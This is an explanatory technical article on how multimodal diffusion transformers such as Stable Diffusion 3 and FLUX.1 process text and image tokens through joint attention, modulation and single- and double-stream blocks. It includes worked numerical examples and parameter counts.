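# How multimodal diffusion transformers process text and image tokens, and where concepts are bound

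## From a prompt and noise to an image: the parts of the model

A multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, is a neural network that generates images from written descriptions. It takes in a prompt and random noise as lists of vectors and passes both through the same stack of layers, where each can influence the other. Esser, Kulal and colleagues introduced the design in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stability AI paper behind Stable Diffusion 3. Black Forest Labs' FLUX models and Alibaba's Qwen-Image series build on it.

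Given the prompt "a red cube beside a blue ball", a multimodal diffusion transformer usually paints the cube red and the ball blue, so it must link each color to its object somewhere in its computation. Some researchers want to find where this happens so they can understand the network. Others want to stop the network from producing sexual or violent pictures and need to know which part to change.

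The transformer sits between a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a decoder, which turns the transformer's output into pixels. Developers combine these parts rather freely. For instance, *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with its own 7-billion-parameter transformer, an existing 2-billion-parameter multimodal language model as the text encoder, and a decoder taken unchanged from FLUX.1.

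### Text tokens

The text encoder splits the prompt into words or fragments of words and computes one vector, called a text token, for each. The encoder is a language network that others trained earlier for other purposes, and the developers of the image model normally leave its weights frozen. Its vectors depend on context, so the vector for "cube" in "red cube" can already contain information about "red" before the image generator runs.

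Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders. Two are versions of CLIP, a network that learned to match captions with pictures, and the third is T5, a Google language model that learned from text alone. CLIP supplies 77 text tokens and T5 another 77, so the transformer receives 154. The CLIP encoders also produce a single "pooled" vector for the whole prompt, which keeps only coarse information about it. When Esser and colleagues replaced T5's vectors with zeros, people preferred the resulting images to the full model's in 50% of comparisons on looks and 46% on following the prompt, but only 38% on rendering written words.

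In FLUX.1, T5 supplies all the text tokens and CLIP supplies only the pooled vector. Black Forest Labs never published a technical description of the model, so the standard account is unofficial. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructed the architecture from the public source code. T5 has about 5 billion parameters, compared with 120 million for CLIP, according to *NanoFLUX* (2026). The T5 list has room for 512 tokens. A ten-word prompt fills perhaps a dozen places, and padding tokens, which don't represent any word, fill the rest.

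Since 2025, developers have tended to replace CLIP and T5 with a vision-language model, a chatbot-style language model that also accepts images. Qwen-Image uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and takes the vectors from its last layer as text tokens. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers chose this model because its representations of language and images are already aligned and it can read an image that a user wants to edit. Black Forest Labs (2025) likewise uses the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-3 in FLUX.2. Prompts can also be much longer now, up to about a thousand tokens in Qwen-Image-2.0 (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

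These newer encoders are chat models, which expect their input inside a template with a system instruction and markers for whose turn it is. The template produces tokens too. Qwen-Image discards a fixed number of tokens from the start of the sequence, while FLUX.2 keeps them all. On the short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark for objects, colours and positions, FLUX.2 receives an average of 8.1 tokens from the user's prompt and 33 from the template, according to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

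### Image tokens

A picture has too many pixels for a transformer to treat each one as a token, so these models use an autoencoder, which is also a separate network. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, and its decoder turns that grid back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, the latent image has an eighth of the picture's height and width, with 16 numbers at each position. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, becomes 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 numbers.

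The model then cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions. A learned matrix turns the 4 × 16 = 64 numbers in each patch into an image token, a vector of the network's working width (3,072 in FLUX.1). The 64 by 64 grid gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 image tokens, each representing a square of 16 by 16 pixels. With the 512 text tokens, FLUX.1 processes 1,536 tokens for a 512 by 512 pixel image. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image has 4,096 image tokens (*FreeFlux*, 2025). A map that locates a concept in particular image tokens can be no finer than these 16 by 16 pixel squares.

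Some recent autoencoders reduce height and width further. The one in Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers per position, so each 16-by-16-pixel square is still represented by 64 numbers. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses the same factor but stores 128 numbers per position.

When a user supplies only a prompt, the autoencoder's encoder isn't used, because the latent starts as random noise. The encoder is used in training and in editing, where the user also supplies a picture. *DiTailed* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for editing, in which the supplied picture goes through the same encoder and patching, and its tokens, called reference tokens, join the sequence alongside the noisy ones. Mage-Flow's editing version uses an extra coordinate in the position code to distinguish reference tokens from the tokens of the picture being generated.

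### Rectified flow

The transformer's task is to turn noise into a latent that fits the prompt. Nearly all current MM-DiTs learn it by a method called rectified flow. Take the latent x₀ of a real picture and an array ε of the same size, filled with random numbers from a normal distribution. Mix the two in a proportion set by the noise level t, which runs from 0 to 1:

zₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 this is the clean picture and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, zₜ travels along a straight line, with the constant velocity ε − x₀. The network receives zₜ, the noise level and the prompt c, and outputs its estimate v of that velocity. Training lowers the squared error, averaged over many pictures, noises and noise levels:

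loss = average of ‖v(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

This is the convention of Esser and colleagues, and all noise levels below follow it, with 0 for the picture and 1 for noise. Greenberg and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* instead put the noise at t = 0 and the picture at t = 1, which also reverses the sign of the velocity.

To generate a picture, a sampler starts at t = 1 with fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. The simplest rule is the Euler step. For a step of length h,

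zₜ₋ₕ = zₜ − h·v(zₜ, t, c)

Suppose one number in the latent has the clean value 2 and the noise value −1. At t = 0.75 the mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the true velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network outputs −2.8, its squared error is 0.04. A step of 0.25 with the true velocity gives −0.25 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.5, which is the mixture at t = 0.5.

Although the path is straight, the sampler needs more than one step because the network cannot predict at the start which picture lies at the end. Many pictures fit the prompt, and the squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average velocity over all of them. Suppose the clean value is either 2 or −2, with equal chances, and the noise happens to be 0.4. The average clean value is 0, so the best prediction at t = 1 is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and a single full step lands on 0, which is neither of the possible values. In a picture,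 this averaging produces a blur. If the sampler takes two half steps instead, the first leads to 0.2 at t = 0.5. At that point, a clean value of 2 has a probability of about 83%, because it would require noise of −1.6, which is more likely than the noise of 2.4 required by −2. The second step then lands on 1.33, and using more steps gets closer to 2. The sampler settles on one picture gradually, so several later studies examine when a concept appears as well as where.

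The number of steps varies a lot. Researchers often run FLUX.1 [dev], the version with public weights for non-commercial use, for 50 steps, as in *Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025). Large models need fewer. In the biggest Stable Diffusion 3 model, going from 50 steps to 10 lowered the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well picture and prompt match, by only 0.14%, and going to 5 lowered it by 2.71%. Developers can also reduce the number of steps through distillation, which trains a fast student model to imitate a slow teacher. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a 40-step version and a distilled 4-step version, and the 9-billion-parameter model in The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing to consumer graphics* also needs only four steps. An intervention "in the first ten steps" therefore covers a fifth of a 50-step run and can't be applied as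 described to a 4-step run.

Steps are sometimes unevenly spaced in t. A large picture needs more noise to destroy it than a small one, so at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels Esser and colleagues replace each level t by 3t/(1 + 2t). This moves the halfway step to t = 0.75, so the first half of the steps takes place while the latent is still mostly noise.

### Guidance

Samplers usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt, since the plain prediction tends to follow it too loosely. In classifier-free guidance the network runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with empty text (∅), and the sampler stretches the difference by a guidance scale s:

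v = v(∅) + s·(v(c) − v(∅))

A scale of 1 returns the prediction made with the prompt. If the two outputs are −3 with the prompt and −2 without it, a scale of 3.5 gives −2 + 3.5 × (−1) = −5.5. This works only if the network has also been trained without text. In their comparison of training methods, Esser and colleagues blanked each of the three encoders independently with a probability of 46.4%, so all three were blank in about a tenth of training steps.

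FLUX.1 [dev] avoids the second run. Its developers distilled it from the larger commercial model, FLUX.1 [pro], so that it takes the guidance scale as an input and produces an already guided velocity in one pass. This matters for editing activations because ordinary guidance produces two sets of them per step, and it multiplies the effect on the velocity of an edit to the prompted run alone by s.

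### Inside the transformer

Each denoising step sends all the tokens through a stack of blocks (60 in Qwen-Image). A block computes a correction for every token and adds it to that token's vector. The running total is the token's residual stream, and later blocks can use whatever earlier ones added to it. Researchers can read or alter the stream between any two blocks, and much of the evidence on concepts comes from doing so.

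Each block contains two kinds of computation. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result. In Qwen-Image, it expands the vector from 3,072 numbers to 12,288.

For attention, the block multiplies each token by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys do the matching. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair, and a high score means that the first token takes much from the second. What it takes is the second token's value. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is the one that *DreamRenderer* (2025) gives for FLUX:

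Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to give positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose an image token in the region that will become the cube has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the text tokens "cube", "red" and "ball". Leaving out all other tokens, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the image token receives the three values mixed in those proportions. A large weight does not prove a large effect, because the value it multiplies may be small or irrelevant.

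A block runs this operation many times in parallel, each time with different matrices, and each copy is called an attention head. Qwen-Image has 24 heads per block, with 128 numbers each, for a full width of 3,072. One head may match colours with objects while another links neighbouring patches, so some researchers look for concepts in single heads.

The blocks also receive the noise level, separately from the tokens. FLUX.1 converts the noise level, the guidance scale and CLIP's pooled vector into vectors of equal length and adds them. Every block uses the sum to compute numbers that scale, shift and gate its activations, a process called modulation. *SHIFT* (2026) points out that the prompt therefore enters FLUX.1 twice, through the text tokens and through the pooled vector. If image tokens are prevented from attending to text tokens, the prompt can still influence the image through the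 pooled vector.

After the last block, a final matrix converts each image token into the 64 velocity numbers for its patch. The sampler uses these velocities to update the latent, and the next pass begins. After the last step, the decoder converts the latent into an image.

### What changed from the U-Net

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. Its self-attention layers passed information between image positions. In its cross-attention layers, image positions supplied the queries and the text encoder's vectors supplied the keys and values. The formula was the same as above, but information went only from text to image. Every cross-attention layer used the same encoding of the prompt at every denoising step.

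Esser and colleagues argued that a fixed text encoding was a poor choice and tested alternatives on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. Their MM-DiT, which processes text and image tokens in a joint attention operation, beat a transformer with cross-attention on validation loss, CLIP score and FID (a statistical distance between generated and real pictures). Joint attention alone does not explain the gain, because a transformer that also put text and image tokens in one sequence, but applied the same weights to both, did worse than the cross-attention model. MM-DiT uses separate weights for the two kinds of token.

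This change considerably affects where concepts can lie. In a U-Net, the vector for "cube" is a fixed input, so whatever the network computes about this particular cube, such as its position or shade of red, has to be in the image features. In an MM-DiT, the text tokens have their own residual streams, and image content can flow into them. By the middle of the stack, the "cube" token may hold information about the cube in the half-finished picture. The token loses that information at the end of each denoising step, because the next step starts again from the encoder's original text tokens and only the latent carries over. The information can therefore affect the picture only if it reaches the image tokens before the last block.

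## Joint attention: how text and image tokens read each other

In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens can exchange information only through attention, which they share in every block. A text token can therefore hold information about the unfinished image only if it has attended to image tokens. The blocks are double-stream, with one set of weights for text tokens and another for image tokens. Esser and colleagues compare this arrangement to two independent transformers that join their sequences for the attention operation.

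Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the version with 2 billion parameters, represents each token as a vector of 1,536 numbers. Each block has 24 attention heads that work with 64 numbers each. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model processes 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. CLIP supplies 77 of the text tokens and T5 supplies 256, up from 77 in the original Stable Diffusion 3 paper. T5's vectors have 4,096 numbers and the joined vectors of the two CLIP encoders have 2,048, so the model pads the CLIP vectors with zeros. A learned matrix then reduces every text token to 1,536 numbers.

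### Normalisation and modulation

The block begins by normalising each token. Take a token's residual-stream vector x, and let μ be the mean of its numbers and σ their standard deviation. The block computes

LN(x) = (x − μ) / σ

h = γ ⊙ LN(x) + β

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, γ is a list of scales and β a list of shifts. Suppose a token has only four numbers, (3, 1, 3, 1). Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalisation gives (1, −1, 1, −1). With the scales (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and the shifts (0, 0, 0, 1), the result is (2, −1, 0.5, 0).

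Normalisation removes the vector's overall size. If a researcher doubles every number in a token, the next block receives the same h. But the doubled vector stays in the residual stream, so whatever later blocks add is smaller relative to it. Lengthening a token without changing its direction therefore has a different effect from changing its direction.

In an ordinary transformer, γ and β are fixed after training. Here the block recomputes them at every denoising step from a conditioning vector, which combines the noise level with the pooled text vector (2,048 numbers in Stable Diffusion 3). For each of the two streams, a learned layer turns the conditioning vector into six lists of numbers: a scale, shift and gate for the attention step, and another three for the MLP. The block applies the gates later, when it adds its results to the residual stream.

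The noise level adjusts each block's scales, shifts and gates, so the same block can amplify some features while the latent is mostly noise and others when only fine detail remains to be added. The pooled text vector also adjusts them, based on the prompt as a whole.

But every image token in a block receives the same γ and β. For the prompt "a red cube beside a blue ball", modulation can strengthen a feature for redness wherever that feature already occurs, but it can't make one region red and another blue unless the tokens in those regions already differ. Attribute binding, which means attaching each colour to the right object, needs information that differs between tokens, and the pooled vector doesn't provide it.

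### Queries, keys and values

Next, the block turns the modulated tokens into queries, keys and values. If H_txt contains the modulated text tokens as rows and H_img the image tokens, then

Q_txt = H_txt · Wq_txt, K_txt = H_txt · Wk_txt, V_txt = H_txt · Wv_txt

Q_img = H_img · Wq_img, K_img = H_img · Wk_img, V_img = H_img · Wv_img

The six matrices are all different because, according to Esser and colleagues, text and image vectors are conceptually quite different. A text token may represent redness with one pattern of numbers and an image token with another. Separate matrices let the block turn both patterns into matching queries and keys, while each stream keeps its own representation.

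Many models then normalise the queries and keys. Esser and colleagues added this step after training became unstable. They had first trained on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and when they moved to higher resolutions with numbers of reduced precision, the loss could diverge. Full precision would have cured the problem but made training about twice as slow. The cause was that attention scores kept growing until nearly all of the weight fell on a few keys, an effect they observed in the last blocks of the network. The remedy, called RMSNorm, divides a query or key by the root mean square of its numbers and multiplies it by a learned scale g:

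RMSNorm(q) = g ⊙ q / √(mean of the squared entries of q)

After this step, the score depends on the angle between the query and key and no longer on their lengths (Lu, 2026). With 64 numbers per head and a learned scale g of 1, every query and key has length 8. Their dot product is 64 times the cosine of the angle between them, and dividing by √64 leaves 8 times the cosine. Scores then lie between −8 and 8, although training can widen this range by raising g.

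### Position coding

Attention ignores the order of tokens, so the model has to encode the position of each image patch separately. FLUX.1 does this with rotary position embeddings. They take the numbers of a query or key in pairs, treat each pair as a point in a plane and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query and a key both contain the pair (1, 0), that pair contributes 1 to their dot product when the two tokens are at the same position. If the difference in position turns one pair by 60 degrees relative to the other, it contributes 0.5. The effect of the rotation depends only on this difference, so it is the same for two neighbouring patches anywhere in the picture. Some pairs encode the row and others the column, and within each group the pairs rotate at different speeds.

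Greenberg found from FLUX.1's source code that each image token has a position with three coordinates, (0, row, column), while all 512 text tokens have the position (0, 0, 0). Text queries and keys therefore don't rotate, and the transformer can't distinguish the first word from the fifth by its place in the list. If someone shuffled the text tokens after T5 had produced them, FLUX.1 would generate the same picture, apart from rounding errors.

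The prompts "a red cube beside a blue ball" and "a blue cube beside a red ball" contain the same words. FLUX.1 can distinguish them only because the encoders have already recorded the difference, T5 in the vectors for the individual words and CLIP in the pooled vector. So part of attribute binding happens before the image generator starts.

The relative position of an image token and a text token is the image token's distance from the top left corner, where row and column are both zero. Their attention score can depend on this distance, so a head could in principle match the word "left" with image tokens in low-numbered columns.

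Stable Diffusion 3 uses an older method. It adds a position code to each image token once, before the first block, and adds none to the text tokens. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 16 rows of tokens, and a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image has 64. Esser and colleagues use the same range of coordinates for both, so the rows of the larger image are spaced a quarter as far apart, and its top and bottom keep the codes they had in low-resolution training. For wide or tall images, the coordinates extend beyond that range.

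### One softmax over all tokens

The block now joins the text and image queries into one matrix Q, and does the same for keys and values. Each head applies the attention formula to all the tokens together. The softmax produces the attention matrix A, which has one row for each token that reads and one column for each token being read. It normalizes each row, so the weights in a row add up to 1 across text and image tokens together. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 333 text tokens and 4,096 image tokens give A 4,429 rows and 4,429 columns, or about 19.6 million weights for each head in each block.

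The matrix has four parts:

| Which tokens read which | Number of weights | Share of the matrix | Label in Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reads image | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | 85.5% | I2I |
| Image reads text | 4,096 × 333 = 1,363,968 | 7.0% | T2I |
| Text reads image | 333 × 4,096 = 1,363,968 | 7.0% | I2T |
| Text reads text | 333 × 333 = 110,889 | 0.6% | T2T |

The labels in the last column follow the flow of information, so "T2I" means that image tokens read text tokens. Other papers name the reading token first, so their "T2I" means that text tokens read image tokens. The order of the tokens in the matrix also varies. Stable Diffusion 3 puts image tokens first, while FLUX.1 puts text tokens first. This doesn't affect the computation, but it changes which corner of the matrix each part occupies.

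The output for each kind of token is a sum of two terms. If A_img,txt stands for the weights with which image tokens read text tokens, and so on, then

O_img = A_img,img · V_img + A_img,txt · V_txt

O_txt = A_txt,img · V_img + A_txt,txt · V_txt

The terms in the first line correspond roughly to a U-Net's self-attention and cross-attention, and Shin and colleagues found that they serve similar purposes. In the second line, text reading text continues the kind of processing done by the text encoder, while text reading image has no counterpart in the U-Net.

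An appendix to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a different formula. It applies a separate softmax to each part of the matrix and multiplies the results by the reading stream's own values. Under this formula, text tokens would never receive image content. It is probably a notation error, because it conflicts with the single operation that Esser and colleagues, Greenberg, and Shin and colleagues all describe.

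Shin and colleagues edited pictures by generating one from a source prompt and another from an edited prompt. During the first 20% of the steps, they replaced the second run's attention matrix with the first's. When the prompts differed a lot, the picture changed in unwanted ways, because weights computed with the source prompt's text tokens multiplied the values of the edited prompt's tokens. A weight computed for one word could therefore be applied to an unrelated one. Replacing only the image tokens' queries and keys avoided the problem and still preserved the layout. Replacing only the part of the attention matrix where image tokens attend to each other gave nearly the same result.

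In normal use, optimised routines compute the attention output piece by piece and never write out the whole attention matrix. Researchers who want to look at the attention weights have to use a slower method. On Shin and colleagues' graphics card, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium took 7.1 seconds to generate a 28-step image with the optimised routine and 20.5 seconds without it.

### Back into the two streams

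After attention, the block splits the output back into text rows and image rows. Each token has received 64 numbers from each of the 24 heads, or 1,536 in all. An output matrix then mixes these numbers, with separate matrices for text and image. Lu shows that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. A researcher can therefore remove or scale one head without changing what the others add in that block.

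The block then adds the result to the residual stream, after multiplying it by the gate g_attn that the conditioning vector supplied. For the tokens of either stream,

x ← x + g_attn ⊙ (O · W_out)

The gate has one entry for each of the 1,536 numbers. When an entry is close to zero, attention barely changes the corresponding number. The gates depend on the noise level, so a block can change the image tokens a lot at the start of generation and little at the end. The text stream has its own gates, which control how much of the attention output is added to the text tokens.

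The MLP follows, with its own normalisation, scale, shift and gate:

x ← x + g_mlp ⊙ MLP(γ_mlp ⊙ LN(x) + β_mlp)

Text and image tokens have separate MLPs, each with an inner width of 6,144. The MLP can transform the information that attention has brought into a token. For instance, it could combine "cube" and "red" into a feature that stands for a red cube.

### A worked example

An example with one text token and two image tokens is small enough to follow by hand. The prompt is "a cube", with no colour specified, and the half-finished picture contains a reddish cube on a plain background. The example uses a single attention head whose queries and keys are single numbers, so √dₖ = 1. The values have two numbers, the first standing for "cube" and the second for "red". The example leaves out modulation, the normalisation of queries and keys, and position coding.

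| Token | Query | Key | Value (cube, red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: "cube" | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Image: cube region | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| Image: background | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Start with the text token. Its query is 1, so its scores with the three keys are 1 × 1 = 1, 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 0 = 0. Raising e to these powers gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The output is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 0) = (0.24, 0.67). The same steps for all three tokens give:

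| Reading token | Weight on "cube" | Weight on cube region | Weight on background | Output (cube, red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: "cube" | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | (0.24, 0.67) |
| Image: cube region | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 | (0.12, 0.87) |
| Image: background | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | (0.24, 0.09) |

Suppose the text token's residual stream was (3, 0) before the block, the output matrix changes nothing, and both gate entries are 0.5. The new residual stream is (3 + 0.5 × 0.24, 0 + 0.5 × 0.67) = (3.12, 0.33). The token for "cube" now contains some red, although the prompt contains no colour word. If the cube region's residual stream was (0, 2), it becomes (0.06, 2.43) with the same gate values, so that image token now contains a little of the word "cube".

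Attention updates all three tokens at once, using values computed before the update. The background token took 0.24 of its output from "cube", but that value did not yet include red. An image token can pick up red from the word only in the next block. Information can therefore travel between parts of the picture directly in one block, or through a text token in at least two.

The text token loses its information about the color red at the end of the denoising step. Kang and colleagues examined the text tokens at each of the 24 blocks and observed that the pattern across blocks looks much the same from one step to the next. This suggests that the text stream follows a similar path each time, although there could still be small differences that reflect the changing image.

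### Text and image keys compete

The weights in a row add up to 1, so more attention to one key leaves less for the others. In the example, adding ten more background tokens with a key of 0 leaves the original scores unchanged but raises the sum for the text token from 11.11 to 21.11. The text token's weight on itself drops from 0.24 to 0.13, and its weight on the cube region drops from 0.67 to 0.35.

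Real pictures have thousands of image tokens, so text tokens would receive only a small share of the attention if all scores were equal. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, each row has 4,429 scores, and the 333 text tokens would together receive 333 / 4,429 = 7.5%. Most of those text tokens are padding. The words of a ten-word prompt fill perhaps two dozen positions across CLIP and T5, which would together receive about half a percent.

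The network overcomes this disadvantage with high scores, because the softmax is exponential. If all the other scores are 0, a word needs a score of ln 4,428, or about 8.4, to receive half of an image token's attention. With normalised queries and keys and a learned scale of 1, a perfect match scores only 8, which gives the word 40% of the attention. A head that concentrates on one word therefore needs a larger learned scale or negative scores for the irrelevant keys.

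The text's share of attention also depends on the size of the image. At 512 by 512 pixels, the same model has 1,024 image tokens, and equal scores would give the text 24.5% of the attention. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, there are four times as many image tokens, so equal scores would give the text a smaller share. An experiment on attention to text may therefore give somewhat different results at different resolutions.

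In a U-Net, the softmax of a cross-attention layer covered only the text keys, so every image position put all its weight in that layer on text, even when no word was relevant. In joint attention, an image token can give the prompt almost no weight in one head and most of its weight in another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partly restores the old separation. As Shin and colleagues describe, its first 13 blocks have an additional attention operation in which image tokens attend only to image tokens.

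When a text token reads the image, the 4,096 image tokens compete for weights that add up to no more than 1, so if a large object fills half the picture, each of its tokens gets a tiny weight. When image tokens read the text, each has its own row of weights, so all 2,048 tokens of the object can put a high weight on its name at once. Shin and colleagues say this is why the weights from image tokens to text tokens show more clearly where an object is.

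Experiments that block attention also have to account for the shared softmax. The usual way to stop one token from reading another is to set their score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. The softmax then distributes the lost weight over the remaining keys. If the image token for the cube region in the example can no longer read the word "cube", its weight on itself rises from 0.87 to 0.98. So the intervention both removes text content and increases the share of image content, and either change could cause a difference in the picture. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids the second change, but then the weights no longer add up to 1 and the output tends to shrink.

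### How the design compared with its rivals in 2024

The evidence that this design works better than the alternatives comes from the paper that introduced it. Esser and colleagues (2024) compared the designs on CC12M and published the results as curves, from which readers can rank the designs but not measure the differences precisely.

The plain transformer, which uses one set of weights for all tokens, performed worst. UViT, a hybrid of U-Net and transformer, learned much faster than the cross-attention transformer at first, but the cross-attention transformer eventually overtook it. The double-stream design clearly outperformed all three.

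They also tried three sets of weights, giving CLIP tokens and T5 tokens separate sets. This brought only a small gain and needed more parameters and memory, so they kept two sets. The small gain suggests that the advantage of two sets over one doesn't come from size alone. A second set nearly doubles the number of parameters in a block of the same width, but if that were the whole explanation, a third set should have helped considerably too. It seems more likely that text and image vectors differ enough to need separate weights, while the vectors of two text encoders can share them.

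The comparison provides less evidence about the value of letting text tokens attend to the image. The plain transformer allowed this but came last, behind the second-place cross-attention transformer, which did not. The double-stream network combined image access for text tokens with separate weights. None of the other networks had a text stream with its own weights that developed from block to block without attending to the image, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of attending to the image from the benefit of processing the text further.

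FLUX.1, a later model, partly uses a design much like the transformer that ranked last. It starts with double-stream blocks, then switches to single-stream blocks, which apply one set of weights to all tokens.

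## Separate and shared weights: how the depth of the network is organised

FLUX.1 sends its tokens through 19 double-stream blocks and then 38 single-stream blocks. The double-stream blocks follow the design of Stable Diffusion 3. In the single-stream blocks, the same weight matrices process both text and image tokens. Each block contains one joint attention operation, in which text and image tokens can attend to each other, so two thirds of these operations are in the single-stream blocks.

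### The single-stream block, step by step

After the last double-stream block, the model stacks the text and image tokens into one matrix, with one row per token and the text rows first. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the matrix has 1,536 rows of 3,072 numbers.

A single-stream block normalises and modulates the rows to produce h, as a double-stream block does, except that text and image rows receive the same scales and shifts. Greenberg found that a single-stream block computes three lists of modulation numbers (a scale, a shift and a gate) instead of the double-stream block's twelve, because text and image tokens share one set and the MLP has no modulation of its own.

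Attention and the MLP then both start from h. For attention, three shared matrices turn each row into a query, a key and a value, and the softmax runs over all tokens as before. The MLP expands each row to 12,288 numbers and applies its nonlinear function φ. Two output matrices bring the results back to 3,072 numbers, and the block adds their sum to the residual stream through the gate g:

a = Attention(h)

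m = φ(h · W_up)

x ← x + g ⊙ (a · W_out + m · W_down)

Because the queries, keys, values and expanded MLP numbers all come from the same h, one large matrix can produce them together. It turns 3,072 numbers into 3 × 3,072 + 12,288 = 21,504. A second matrix turns the 3,072 attention numbers and 12,288 MLP numbers back into 3,072. A double-stream block needs eight matrix products for the same work, four in each stream, and its MLPs can run only after attention has finished.

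The parallel layout also prevents the MLP in a single-stream block from using what attention adds in that block. Suppose a token's vector has one number for "cube" and one for "red", and the MLP contains a unit that detects red cubes by computing max(0, cube + red − 1.5). The token starts as (1, 0), and attention adds (0, 1). Leaving out normalisation and gates, the MLP of a double-stream block receives (1, 1), and the unit outputs 0.5. The MLP of a single-stream block receives the original (1, 0), so the unit outputs 0. The token leaves the block as (1, 1), and only the next block's MLP can respond to the combination.

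| | Double-stream block | Single-stream block |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One set for text, another for image | One set for all tokens |
| Order of operations | Attention, then MLP | Attention and MLP side by side |
| Modulation | Scale, shift and gate for attention and for the MLP, in each stream | One scale, shift and gate for all tokens |
| What keeps text and image apart | Separate weights | The contents of the vectors and, in part, the position codes |

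The model discards the text rows after the last single-stream block, so that block's updates to them have no effect on the output. Image tokens in this block still attend to the text rows passed on from the previous block.

### Can shared weights treat text and image differently?

Greenberg says that sharing weights makes a block less flexible, because it has to process text and image tokens identically. The block does apply the same operations to both, but the effects can differ a lot, because a matrix acts differently on vectors that point in different directions.

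A shared weight matrix can behave like two separate ones if text and image tokens use different parts of the network's width. In a network with a width of four, for example, text tokens might use only the first two numbers, as in (1, 2, 0, 0), and image tokens only the last two, as in (0, 0, 1, 2). When the block multiplies both tokens by the same matrix, only the matrix's top two rows affect the result for the text token, because its other numbers are zero, and only the bottom two affect the result for the image token. However, each kind of token has only half the width to work with.

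A trained network can fall anywhere between this arrangement and complete overlap. It might use the same direction for redness in words and in image patches, but separate directions for grammar and fine texture. The architecture doesn't determine how much is shared, so researchers have to measure it.

In FLUX.1, position codes distinguish every image token from the text tokens except the one in the top left corner, which has the same position as all the text tokens, (0, 0, 0). In a single-stream block, that patch differs from a word only in the contents of its vector.

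### Where FLUX.1's 12 billion parameters are

A matrix that turns d numbers into d numbers has d² weights. FLUX.1 has a width of d = 3,072, so d² is about 9.44 million. Most of the network consists of matrices whose size is a simple multiple of d².

In a double-stream block, each stream has 3d² weights for queries, keys and values, and d² for the attention output. The MLP expands the vector fourfold and compresses it back, which takes 4d² + 4d² = 8d² weights. The modulation layer turns a conditioning vector of length d into six lists of length d, which takes 6d². The total is 18d² weights per stream and 36d² (340 million) per block.

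A single-stream block has 4d² weights for attention, 8d² for the MLP and 3d² for modulation. The total is 15d², or 142 million. For the whole stack, in billions of weights:

| | 19 double-stream blocks | 38 single-stream blocks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.87 |
| MLP | 2.87 | 2.87 | 5.74 |
| Modulation | 2.15 | 1.08 | 3.23 |
| Total | 6.46 | 5.38 | 11.83 |

(Some rows and columns are off by 0.01 because the entries are rounded.) The remaining layers, which mainly project the tokens and conditions to the working width, add less than 0.1 billion weights. The total is about 11.9 billion, which agrees with Greenberg's figure of 12 billion. The formula also works for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has a stated size of 2 billion. Its 24 double-stream blocks of width 1,536 should have 24 × 36 × 1,536² = 2.04 billion weights.

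FLUX.1 uses 3.2 billion parameters, more than a quarter of its weights, for modulation. It applies these weights once per denoising step for the whole image, while it applies the others once for every token. Modulation treats all tokens in a stream alike, so it can't bind attributes by itself.

The 19 double-stream blocks have the same total number of attention and MLP weights as the 38 single-stream blocks, because each single-stream block has half as many of these weights as a double-stream block. It is unknown whether the developers chose the block counts for this reason.

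### What sharing saves

Sharing weights between text and image tokens saves memory. If all 57 blocks of FLUX.1 were double-stream, they would have 57 × 36d² = 19.4 billion weights and occupy about 39 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 24 gigabytes for the actual model.

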